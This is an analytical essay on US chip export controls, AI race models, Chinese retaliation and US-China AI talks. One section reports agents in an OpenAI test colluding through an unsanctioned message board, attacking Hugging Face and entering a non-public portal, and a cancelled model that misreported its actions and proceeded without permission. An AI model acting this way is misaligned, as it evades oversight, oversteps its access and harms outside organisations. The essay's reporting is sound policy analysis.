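In the model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a careless team that finishes six months later does no harm. Real followers can cause disasters, especially if they publish their AI models, so the formula overstates how much a lead protects. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot pause, watch their rivals or agree to a common law. Finally, a disaster in the model can be no worse than losing to a bitter enemy, although human extinction presumably would be.

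Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues change that last assumption in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states choose between pausing, which is safe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and a catastrophe can do more harm than winning does good. When the two states are nearly level, both race unless they fear catastrophe a great deal. When one is far ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing for a small chance of overtaking it. This supports Amodei's claim that parity is dangerous. But a large lead that makes America careful may also make China reckless, and China could win by racing while America pauses.

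*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which two firms can stop, advance at full speed, or choose any speed in between, and can change speed at any moment. The safe level of capability rises steadily, but more slowly than a firm can advance at full speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm exceeds that level. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, it is no longer stable for both to race at full speed, and there is an equilibrium in which the follower races while the leader advances to a chosen point and then stops until either the safe level or the follower catches up. At intermediate levels of danger both patterns are stable, so the outcome depends heavily on what each firm expects the other to do.

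The leader can stop only until the follower catches up. Suppose the leader is ahead by 12 months of full-speed work, and the safe level rises half as fast as a firm advances at full speed. The leader can then stop for up to 12 months, during which the safe level rises by the equivalent of six months of full-speed progress. A larger lead would allow a longer stop. This is close to what Amodei had in mind, and it works without a government if the leader fears disaster enough.

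The two models differ on the effects of secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when none knows anyone's capability, because a team that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder, because a firm can secretly build a lead before its rival can respond. The second result seems more relevant to AI companies, which often use models internally before releasing them and can react to what their rivals do.

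*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the 2013 model a promise from the winner to share its profits, which reduces hostility even if no one has a lead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race as a contest between two equal players, though it notes that private companies and smaller states may also be players.

### Did American developers spend the lead on care?

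OpenAI and Anthropic each weakened their written safety policies in at least one respect while China was behind. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safety measures fell short. It argued that stopping alone would leave AI development to less careful rivals, but it still expected to delay development if it was in the lead and saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

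Anthropic's revision closely follows the lead-time argument, since it makes delay depend on having a lead. But that lead must be over all competitors, including OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's clause also applies to any developer, so a lead over China alone isn't enough for either company.

Outside reviews are better evidence than company policies, which are only promises. In October 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If Anthropic had used much of its lead over China to work on safety, its safeguards would probably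 have provided more of the reassurance. However, Anthropic did let METR look closely enough to reach this conclusion, which a company thinking only about speed would not do.

The break-ins of July 2026 count more heavily against the argument. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Parrack lists other incidents involving OpenAI's agents that summer, such as agents using a German software wiki as a message board and entering a non-public Australian Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity.

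A lead gives a developer time to take precautions but does not ensure that it takes them. OpenAI was well ahead of any Chinese developer and had time to isolate its test machines properly, but it did so only after the damage was done. The lead may still have helped, because OpenAI might have been even more careless with a Chinese rival a week behind.

OpenAI slowed down afterwards. It paused training more than once and, in late September, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more inclined to proceed without permission.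 The article described such a cancellation as rare.

OpenAI's cancellation of the model is the best example of an American company giving up time for safety, but China's position probably had little to do with it. OpenAI made the decision after a summer of embarrassing incidents, even though Anthropic and Google were close rivals. It also planned to keep building more capable models while making them safer.

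That month Amodei published a call to slow the whole industry. He wrote that AI was speeding up the development of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He did not cite China's lag as a reason to slow down, and it figured only in his argument that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice America's lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea.

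Parrack estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this makes the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, so it could run at just over half speed and still keep pace. The national ratio is closer to five to one if it includes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the American laboratory may have less room to slow down than he estimates. Parrack also argues that a steadier pace might not delay research at all, because OpenAI had already lost weeks to months to failed training runs and forced pauses.

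The American lead has some value for safety because it makes a slowdown easier to defend, and the export controls helped to preserve that lead. By December 2026, though, this argument was still mostly about what the companies could do next.

### Did it make Washington more willing to regulate?

Amodei hoped that a lead over China would weaken the main objection to safety laws, but politicians kept making it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how Vice President Vance told an audience in Paris that only American leadership could protect American AI, and how Google urged a "pro-innovation approach" in the name of national security. In September 2026 President Trump said both that America was leading China and that whoever wins AI wins. The second belief leaves little room for giving up any of that lead for safety, however large it is.

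*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks in which capabilities America should lead, by how much and for how long. Without answers, nobody can say when the country is far enough ahead to slow down. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped to write the controls before joining Anthropic, told the Senate on the company's behalf in December 2025 that chips were the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). His argument for protecting a lead would apply equally to a lead of six months or six years.

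The White House became more receptive after the summer's incidents, and by November it had issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. The timing again suggests that accidents persuaded people more than the American lead did.

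### The closest rivals are American

In the race model, *D* is the gap between the best team and the second best. If both are American, slowing Chinese teams doesn't change *D*. Suppose Anthropic is 0.05 ahead of OpenAI and 0.45 ahead of DeepSeek, and both rivals have a hostility of 0.5. If DeepSeek were its only rival, Anthropic could choose a safety level of 0.9. With OpenAI in the race, it can choose only 0.1, even if DeepSeek falls further behind.

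American companies may mind each other's success less than a Chinese company would. At a hostility of 0.1, Anthropic could maintain a safety level of 0.5 while competing with OpenAI. But the two companies compete for the same customers and investors, which gives them a strong reason to mind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) calls this race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes" and points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, was winning it.

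Amodei accepts part of this. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic can do more to move other companies towards better safety practices if it leads, but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is then encouraging two races, one towards superintelligence and one towards a standard of safety that he considers much too low. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this hurts its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

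Amodei gave his best answer to ChinaTalk in 2025, when he said that a single law can bind every American company but can't bind China. A lead over China would then let America adopt such a law without falling behind, and the law would stop American companies from undercutting each other. This argument is coherent, but it requires both the lead and the law. In November 2026 Amodei was still offering an early outline of federal legislation, and in September he had acknowledged that some forms of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. America had the chip controls for four years without a federal law of this kind, so the race between its own companies continued much as before.

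### Does it matter who leads?

Holding back Chinese developers does more for safety if they are less careful than American ones, and the available evidence suggests that their models are easier to misuse. The blog gu-log (2026) summarises an essay in which Anthropic cites tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic also cites an independent assessment in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons less often than American frontier models did.

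The US government and Anthropic both stand to benefit from such results, and R1-0528 dates from May 2025. But bias probably doesn't explain a difference this large.

Keeping China behind doesn't ensure that the most careful American company leads, and some American developers do little better on safety than Chinese ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, graded seven companies on their safety practices in July 2025. Anthropic got the best mark, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. The two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Zhipu (which develops the GLM models), each got an F. Meta and Musk's xAI each got a D, closer to that F than to Anthropic's C+.

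Open-weight release probably matters more than refusal rates, because users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded and its developer can't withdraw it. Leading Chinese developers publish their strongest models much more often than American ones do. If chip controls delay those models by a few months, they also delay when terrorists or criminals can run them without restrictions. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that how powerful a model is matters more than whether it is open. Both points can be true, since publishing a model becomes more dangerous as the model gets stronger. American companies can also eliminate this delay by publishing first, as Meta used to do with its Llama models.

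The evidence on loss of control doesn't support American leadership in the same way. The best-documented cases of AI agents attacking real organisations in 2026 involved American models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. That may be partly because those models were the most capable and their developers disclosed more. Much less is public about how agents behave inside Chinese laboratories, so nobody can say with confidence whether a Chinese developer with the same capabilities would have done worse.

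## Did the controls speed up the race?

The controls probably strengthened China's drive to replace American chips, but there is little sign that they started a Chinese race to superintelligence. China was funding its own chip industry long before the controls began in October 2022, and its government still talks mainly about getting AI widely used. In the United States, politicians and companies have often cited the race with China to oppose safety rules for AI. They did so even while Washington was loosening the chip controls, so the controls are unlikely to be the main reason they make this argument.

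Critics who think the controls backfired describe a chain of events. China loses access to American chips and invests heavily in making its own. Its leaders conclude that America sees AI as the key to world power, and they begin to compete seriously. American politicians then cite China's efforts as a reason not to slow their own companies down. Triolo, in The Cairo Review, calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. Each step needs its own evidence, because China could make more chips without racing to superintelligence, and Americans could warn of a Chinese race that isn't happening.

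### Minerals in return for chips

Beijing retaliated mainly by restricting minerals that American manufacturers need. The first restrictions, in August 2023, required exporters to get approval to sell gallium and germanium, two metals used in high-tech manufacturing (Trivium China, 2024). Rare earths, a group of 17 metals, give Beijing more leverage. China refines more than 90% of the world's supply (Global Rift, *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10*, 2026), and the best magnets for electric cars, wind turbines and missiles depend on these metals.

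The table sets the main Chinese measures beside the US action that came before each one.

| Chinese measure | Date | Preceding US action |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | First chip rule, ten months earlier |
| Licences for graphite | Announced 20 October 2023 | Second chip rule, three days earlier |
| Licences for antimony | September 2024 | No major chip rule for almost a year |
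| Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | 3 December 2024 | Controls on memory and chipmaking tools, one day earlier |
| Antitrust investigation of Nvidia | 9 December 2024 | The same controls, a week earlier |
| Licences for seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | Sweeping tariffs, two days earlier |
| Licences for five more rare earths and for some foreign goods containing Chinese ones | 9 October 2025 | Entity List restrictions extended to subsidiaries, ten days earlier |

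China's ban of December 2024 was clearly a response to a US chip rule. Fortune (2024) describes China as "lashing back", and CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), a translation of the ban, notes that the ban immediately followed the American announcement. The graphite licences were probably a response too. But Beijing first used rare earths in a fight over tariffs, and it might have done so even without the chip controls.

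In October 2025 China also wrote its own version of the US foreign direct product rule, covering goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. It had passed the law behind its export controls in 2020, after the US restrictions on Huawei and two years before the US chip controls.

China doesn't always retaliate. It paused the October 2025 measures for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). On 16 November BIS restricted remote access to chips. China's Commerce Ministry protested, but the government then extended another pause, on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban, until 27 January 2027. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) dates that news to 24 November.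 China still required licences for the first seven rare earths, and the short extensions let it renew the threat every two months.

China's retaliatory restrictions did little to speed up AI development in either country, but they gave China something to trade, as Lutnick's bargain of H20 chips for magnets showed. The retaliation thus helped weaken the US controls, which is a different problem from the acceleration that worries critics of a race.

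### Why Beijing turned down Nvidia's chips

A government desperate to catch up might be expected to buy every American chip on offer, but Beijing has refused most of them.

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes China's refusal of the H20 to Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The word recalled the opium trade that Britain forced on China in the nineteenth century, and angry officials quickly told developers not to buy the chip. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in the H20, according to Caixin Global (2025). The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. That proposal was meant to help enforce the controls, but it gave Beijing a reason to distrust chips that could be legally exported.

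In September, another regulator found in a preliminary ruling that Nvidia had broken the conditions of its takeover of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. Fortune (2025) describes Nvidia as caught between the two governments. Phenomenal World reports that the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips, also in September. Any such ban did not last, since Beijing was approving some purchases by the following summer.

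Lutnick's insult was probably the trigger for Chinese officials' resistance rather than the main reason for it, because they were just as reluctant to admit the H200. By May 2026 Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed ByteDance and Tencent to buy up to 100,000 chips each. If the other eight firms had similar allowances, the total would have been up to a million. Beijing planned to admit far fewer. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that Beijing told companies in July to request approval and state how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might be under 200,000. Officials wanted the companies to use these chips for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference. Analysts quoted in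 Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's sales of that generation to China in its latest quarter. Most of them may have arrived earlier or through other buyers, or the figure may be too high.

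If it is right, Beijing was keeping out computing power equal to about a third of the total inside China at the start of the year, and about two-thirds of what Huawei was expected to make in 2026. Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. That is about $110,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

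Beijing was holding back its AI developers to help its chipmakers. A government that expected superintelligence in two or three years, and believed that whoever built it first would dominate the world, would be unlikely to leave the chips in a warehouse. It might if it feared hidden functions in them, or expected Washington to cut off the supply once Chinese companies relied on it. The second fear was reasonable. *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) quotes Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade academy, as saying that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China that same month.

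### What was already under way

China's effort to make its own chips is much older than the controls:

- In 2014 the government set up a national chip fund with 138.7 billion yuan.
- In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for China to supply 70% of its own core components and materials within ten years.
- In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List. Huawei launched its first Ascend AI processor for data centres that August, and Beijing added a second chip fund of about 204 billion yuan in October.
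- In 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC.
- In July 2022, three months before the chip controls, TechInsights reported that the Chinese foundry SMIC was already making chips at the 7-nanometre generation.

Beijing was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before the controls, although earlier American pressure on Huawei had made it more urgent. The controls may still have changed how much Beijing spent. It set up its third chip fund in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). The second fund had been 1.47 times the size of the first, and the same growth would have made the third about 300 billion yuan. The actual fund was some 43 billion yuan, or $6 billion, larger. Two earlier funds are a weak basis for a trend, and the funds leave out much of what local governments and state banks spend. Still, the spending looks more like a faster version of an old policy than a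 new one.

The controls made a larger difference to demand. Before October 2022, Chinese internet companies bought Nvidia's chips because they were better, and had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. The controls gave Huawei customers it could not have won by competing. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and the Financial Times reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that did so.

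Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, has an interest in persuading Americans that their controls are futile. It quotes several experts who say that US pressure speeds up the move to Chinese chips. One of them, Chen Jing, made much the same argument about CUDA as Jensen Huang. But he also admitted that training the next generation of flagship models on Chinese chips would be much harder than running existing models, because thousands of chips must work together reliably for months. He estimated that the H20s and H200s companies already had would sustain their current operations for only six to 12 months. His admission is more persuasive than the experts' boasts because it doesn't suit the newspaper's argument.

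According to The Cairo Review, even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now basically accepts that the controls have accelerated China's AI technology. Phenomenal World argues that DeepSeek's R1 poses a dilemma for supporters of the controls. It says that if DeepSeek managed without American hardware, the hardware isn't essential, and if it obtained banned chips, the controls aren't keeping them out. But DeepSeek used H800s, American chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, so neither case applies.

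The controls brought Huawei customers but also held back its production, so more effort doesn't necessarily mean more chips. Up to the end of 2026, they had probably deprived China of more computing power than they had led it to make. This could change in the 2030s if Chinese firms learn to build chipmaking machines themselves.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China has aimed to be a world leader in AI since at least 2017, when its government published a plan to make it the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its more recent plans focus on using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no date for superintelligence. In April that year, Xi told the Politburo that AI development should be strongly oriented towards applications, and called for self-reliance in advanced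 chips.

Chinese spending supports the same conclusion. Phenomenal World put China's expected AI spending in 2025 at $98 billion, less than a third of the $320 billion that four American companies planned to spend. Xi was trying to slow investment because he feared a glut, and many new Chinese data centres were underused.

Rendall and colleagues observe that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also don't see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as finding that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

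That goes somewhat too far. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal, and Liang Wenfeng has long described DeepSeek's aim as artificial general intelligence (AGI). These are company ambitions rather than a national programme, but the state could adopt them quickly. A secret programme would also leave little public evidence. However, leading Chinese developers were still publishing their strongest models in 2026, which would be odd for a government to allow if it thought those models could give it lasting dominance.

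Beijing showed no clear sign of changing its aims for AI after the controls, but it grew more eager to avoid depending on American hardware. Even a clear change in aims would have been hard to attribute to the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first chip rule and governments everywhere began to take AI more seriously.

The controls may also have made Beijing's aims look more modest than they are. A country short of computing power has good reason to concentrate on useful applications that need little of it, whatever it would do with more. If so, China's restraint is partly a result of the controls, and it might have shown less restraint with twice as many chips.

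### Can talk of a race start one?

Rendall and colleagues argue that an American push to build AGI can start a race with China through a security dilemma. When one state arms to protect itself, its rival can't rule out an attack and arms too, which leaves both less safe. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Chinese leaders who hear such proposals may decide that they have to compete, even if they hadn't planned to. Rendall and colleagues warn that America might then lose the race it had started, provoke a war, or help to bring about AI that nobody controls.

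They draw an analogy with the Cold War, when some people said "better dead than Red", meaning that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if the alternative was falling behind.

Two of the three, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had made a fuller case in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025). They argued that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about its own interests, because it would increase the risk of nuclear war and leave less time for safety research. Winning may also be less valuable than it seems, because the winner might not be able to dominate the losers, who could steal its technology or deter it with nuclear weapons. They thought cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, would bring most of the benefits at much lower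 risk.

This is a good case against America speeding up. It doesn't straightforwardly apply to chip controls, which slow China down without requiring American companies to go faster. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still want the controls, just as they could oppose an arms race but support a ban on selling weapons to a rival. But Beijing may not recognise the distinction. Chinese officials had little reason to interpret Sullivan's 2022 call for the largest possible lead as a plan to slow down later.

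The opposing view is that rivalry over AI would have come anyway. In 2017, the first Trump administration's national security strategy already treated China's economic rise as a threat, and China published its plan to lead in AI. By 2020, the political scientist Graham Allison was writing about a "clash of AI superpowers". Governments respond to what a technology can do as well as to what their rivals say about it. Once AI models could find serious flaws in other countries' software, China would have wanted such models of its own whatever Washington's policy was.

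If that is right, the controls slowed a competitor that would have raced anyway. As in the simple model discussed earlier, that made the race safer only if the American lead grew by more than China's hostility did. Computing power gives a rough estimate of the lead, but nobody has a good measure of the hostility.

Some events would be strong evidence that the race is self-fulfilling. Triolo describes one in which each government decides that the contest has come down to one or two companies and gives them most of the available chips. Another would be Beijing ordering its laboratories to stop publishing their models. By December 2026, Beijing had done neither openly.

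### The race as an argument against safety rules

The effect on American politics is easier to document. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri calls the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He dates its spread to 2022 and describes how officials and companies used it. The main episodes since the start of 2025 include:

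- In February 2025, Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry".
- In March, OpenAI warned the White House of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030", in a submission that also asked for relief from state AI laws.
- In May, Senator Ted Cruz held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", and the House passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said that without it America would lose to China.
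- In December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, arguing that American companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation.
- In September 2026, Trump met Amodei's call for a slowdown with his remark that whoever wins AI wins.

The argument that safety rules would help China doesn't always succeed. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI regulation, and California and New York enacted their frontier AI laws later in 2025. But because of it, supporters of safety rules now have to show that each rule won't help China.

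Abiri thinks that giving up rules on AI fails even as a way to protect national security. The argument for doing so depends on the assumptions that a lead lasts, that rules slow companies down, and that going faster makes the country safer. He disputes the first with figures showing that the gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, though such figures understate the gap on difficult tasks, as Kimi K3's hacking results showed. He answers the second by arguing that good rules can encourage innovation, but he relies largely on research into environmental regulation, which may not apply to AI. His general point still holds, because a lead of several months does not justify giving up rules that would have protected people for years.

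If American leads are short, though, a policy that lengthens them without removing any safety rule looks more attractive, so this is not an argument against chip controls.

Companies were using this rhetoric before the controls began. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that the United States had to leave room for innovation in areas such as facial recognition or fall behind Chinese competitors. The events of December 2025 are better evidence that the controls did not cause the rhetoric, because Trump used it while loosening them. He announced on December 8 that the United States would allow sales of a better chip, the H200, to China. On December 11 he signed an order against state AI laws, telling the states that their laws would help China win.

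The two causes also have different supporters. Sacks and Nvidia wanted looser chip controls and dismissed worries about AI catastrophe, while Amodei wanted tight controls and more regulation. Phenomenal World describes a similar split in the administration between officials focused on a struggle with the Chinese Communist Party and technology executives worried about lost sales. The executives had the most to gain from weak rules at home, and many of them also wanted to sell to China.

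The controls and the rhetoric share the belief that AI could decide which country is more powerful. Officials acted on that belief in 2022, and the US government's backing must have made it easier for others to use. Zuckerberg combined the two in August 2026, when he stressed "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". But DeepSeek's success in January 2025 probably did more to spread the argument than any export rule, because it made the American lead look fragile.

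### Taiwan

Triolo's most serious criticism is that the controls make a war over Taiwan more likely. He argues that if Beijing came to believe American companies were close to AGI with the help of TSMC's chips, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise have considered. The controls could also add to the danger by leaving China with less to lose in a war, since it is already cut off from TSMC's best chips.

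Rendall and colleagues agree that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, but give reasons to doubt that either country would start a war to stop the other's AI. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one attacking the other over activity that looks harmless.

Taking or destroying TSMC's factories in Taiwan would also be a slow way to stop American AI. The United States has most of the world's computing power, and the chips already there would keep working. TSMC has also begun to make advanced chips in Arizona. Chinese developers would suffer too, because the data centres they rent in Southeast Asia need new chips from the same Taiwanese factories. Beijing's claim to Taiwan long predates the chip controls, and its large military exercises of August 2022 came two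 months before the first chip rule.

So far Beijing has not acted as though chips were worth a war, since it has been unwilling to let in hundreds of thousands of them that it could have had by licensing their import. Rendall and colleagues think the risk of war would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. By the autumn of 2026, American companies were publicly reporting how much of their research their AI systems did.

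## Did the controls make an agreement on AI danger easier or harder?

The controls have neither produced an agreement on AI danger nor clearly prevented one. By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons and take part in major military decisions, and that each side should warn the other about serious AI incidents. Washington had traded chips for minerals and money, but there is no public sign that it offered chips in return for a safety commitment. The controls may matter more to a future treaty, because any limit on how developers train AI would require counting and locating chips.

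### From Geneva to Shenzhen

| Meeting | Result on AI | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 (officials) | None announced | China objected to the controls; the US refused to negotiate over them |
| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans should control the use of nuclear weapons | Xi criticised the controls |
| Busan, October 2025 (Trump and Xi) | No commitment | Trump said they discussed Nvidia's chips, but not Blackwell |
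| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Talks followed in September | Beijing hoped to head off new controls |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A dialogue and a channel for alerts | No change to the H200 limit |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans should take part in major military decisions | No change to the H200 limit |

The Geneva talks were the two governments' first dedicated talks on AI. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped write the chip controls, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. American officials said beforehand that they would not negotiate over technology restrictions. They wanted to compare views of the risks, and they complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation protested the restrictions and argued that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. The two governments held no second round before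 Biden left office.

In Lima, Xi complained about "small yard, high fences", Jake Sullivan's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory 16 days later.

The United States and China traded export controls at Busan, in South Korea, but AI safety played no part in the exchange. Washington suspended for a year the rule that extended Entity List restrictions to subsidiaries, and China paused its newest rare-earth controls.

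In 2026 the two governments began to discuss AI alongside trade. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted the May summit to "forestall new U.S. tariffs and export controls". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the American side in the AI talks that followed. Paul Triolo, a critic of the controls, expected officials to start with "basic terms, like what defines a frontier AI model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two governments held their first AI dialogue during a round of trade negotiations.

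When Xi visited the White House that month, he urged that AI stay "under human control" while Trump resisted new curbs (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). The two governments agreed to a further dialogue in November and a channel for AI incidents, though ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain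 Unclear* (2026)).

BIS then issued its remote access rule three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. Trump used the meeting to oppose global AI regulation, while Xi again asked for cooperation on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The clearest result was an agreement, which Bessent described in an interview afterwards, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". He also said that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy and that Trump had taken a "very firm line" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent did not mention one.

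The nuclear and military promises are worth having because AI could cause a catastrophe through a machine's mistake that starts a war. But neither government can check that the other is keeping them, and both had good reasons of their own to keep humans in command. The promises also concern how armies use AI and don't limit what developers train. Chips would matter much more to an agreement that limited training, but neither government has publicly proposed one.

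### Something to trade, or a reason for distrust?

In theory, the controls give Washington a way to bargain, because Chinese developers badly want the chips. It could license a batch each year to companies that let outsiders test their models for dangerous capabilities, and stop if a company broke the agreement. Because chips become outdated quickly, the companies would have a reason to keep complying.

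Washington has not tried trading chips for a safety agreement. It approved H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, not for tests of the buyers' models. Each such sale leaves it with less to offer in exchange for safety commitments. If it passes, the AI OVERWATCH Act would stop presidents, for at least 18 months, from trading the best chips for a safety agreement.

Beijing might not accept the offer either. Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" for H200s, and Chinese officials had kept many of the chips out of China. Chinese companies want American chips more than their government does, but only the government can sign an agreement.

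The opposing view is that the controls convince Beijing that American talk of AI danger is a cover for containing China. Xi announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the chip rules. The initiative calls for AI to remain under human control, but it also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It therefore includes the chip controls among the problems that AI governance should solve.

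Chinese officials used similar language in November 2026. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the remote access rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The Commerce Ministry said the United States had "abused export controls" and departed from what the two leaders had agreed. It also threatened countermeasures (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). Four days before the rule, another spokesperson, asked about a university's purchase of H200s, had accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing Chinese institutions" (Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026)).

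These officials would probably have objected to the controls whatever they thought about AI safety, so their objections don't prove that the controls damaged the talks. But the suspicion is reasonable. A US proposal to freeze training runs at their present size would preserve a lead that US officials had deliberately widened, so a Chinese negotiator would have to ask whether preserving that lead was the real purpose.

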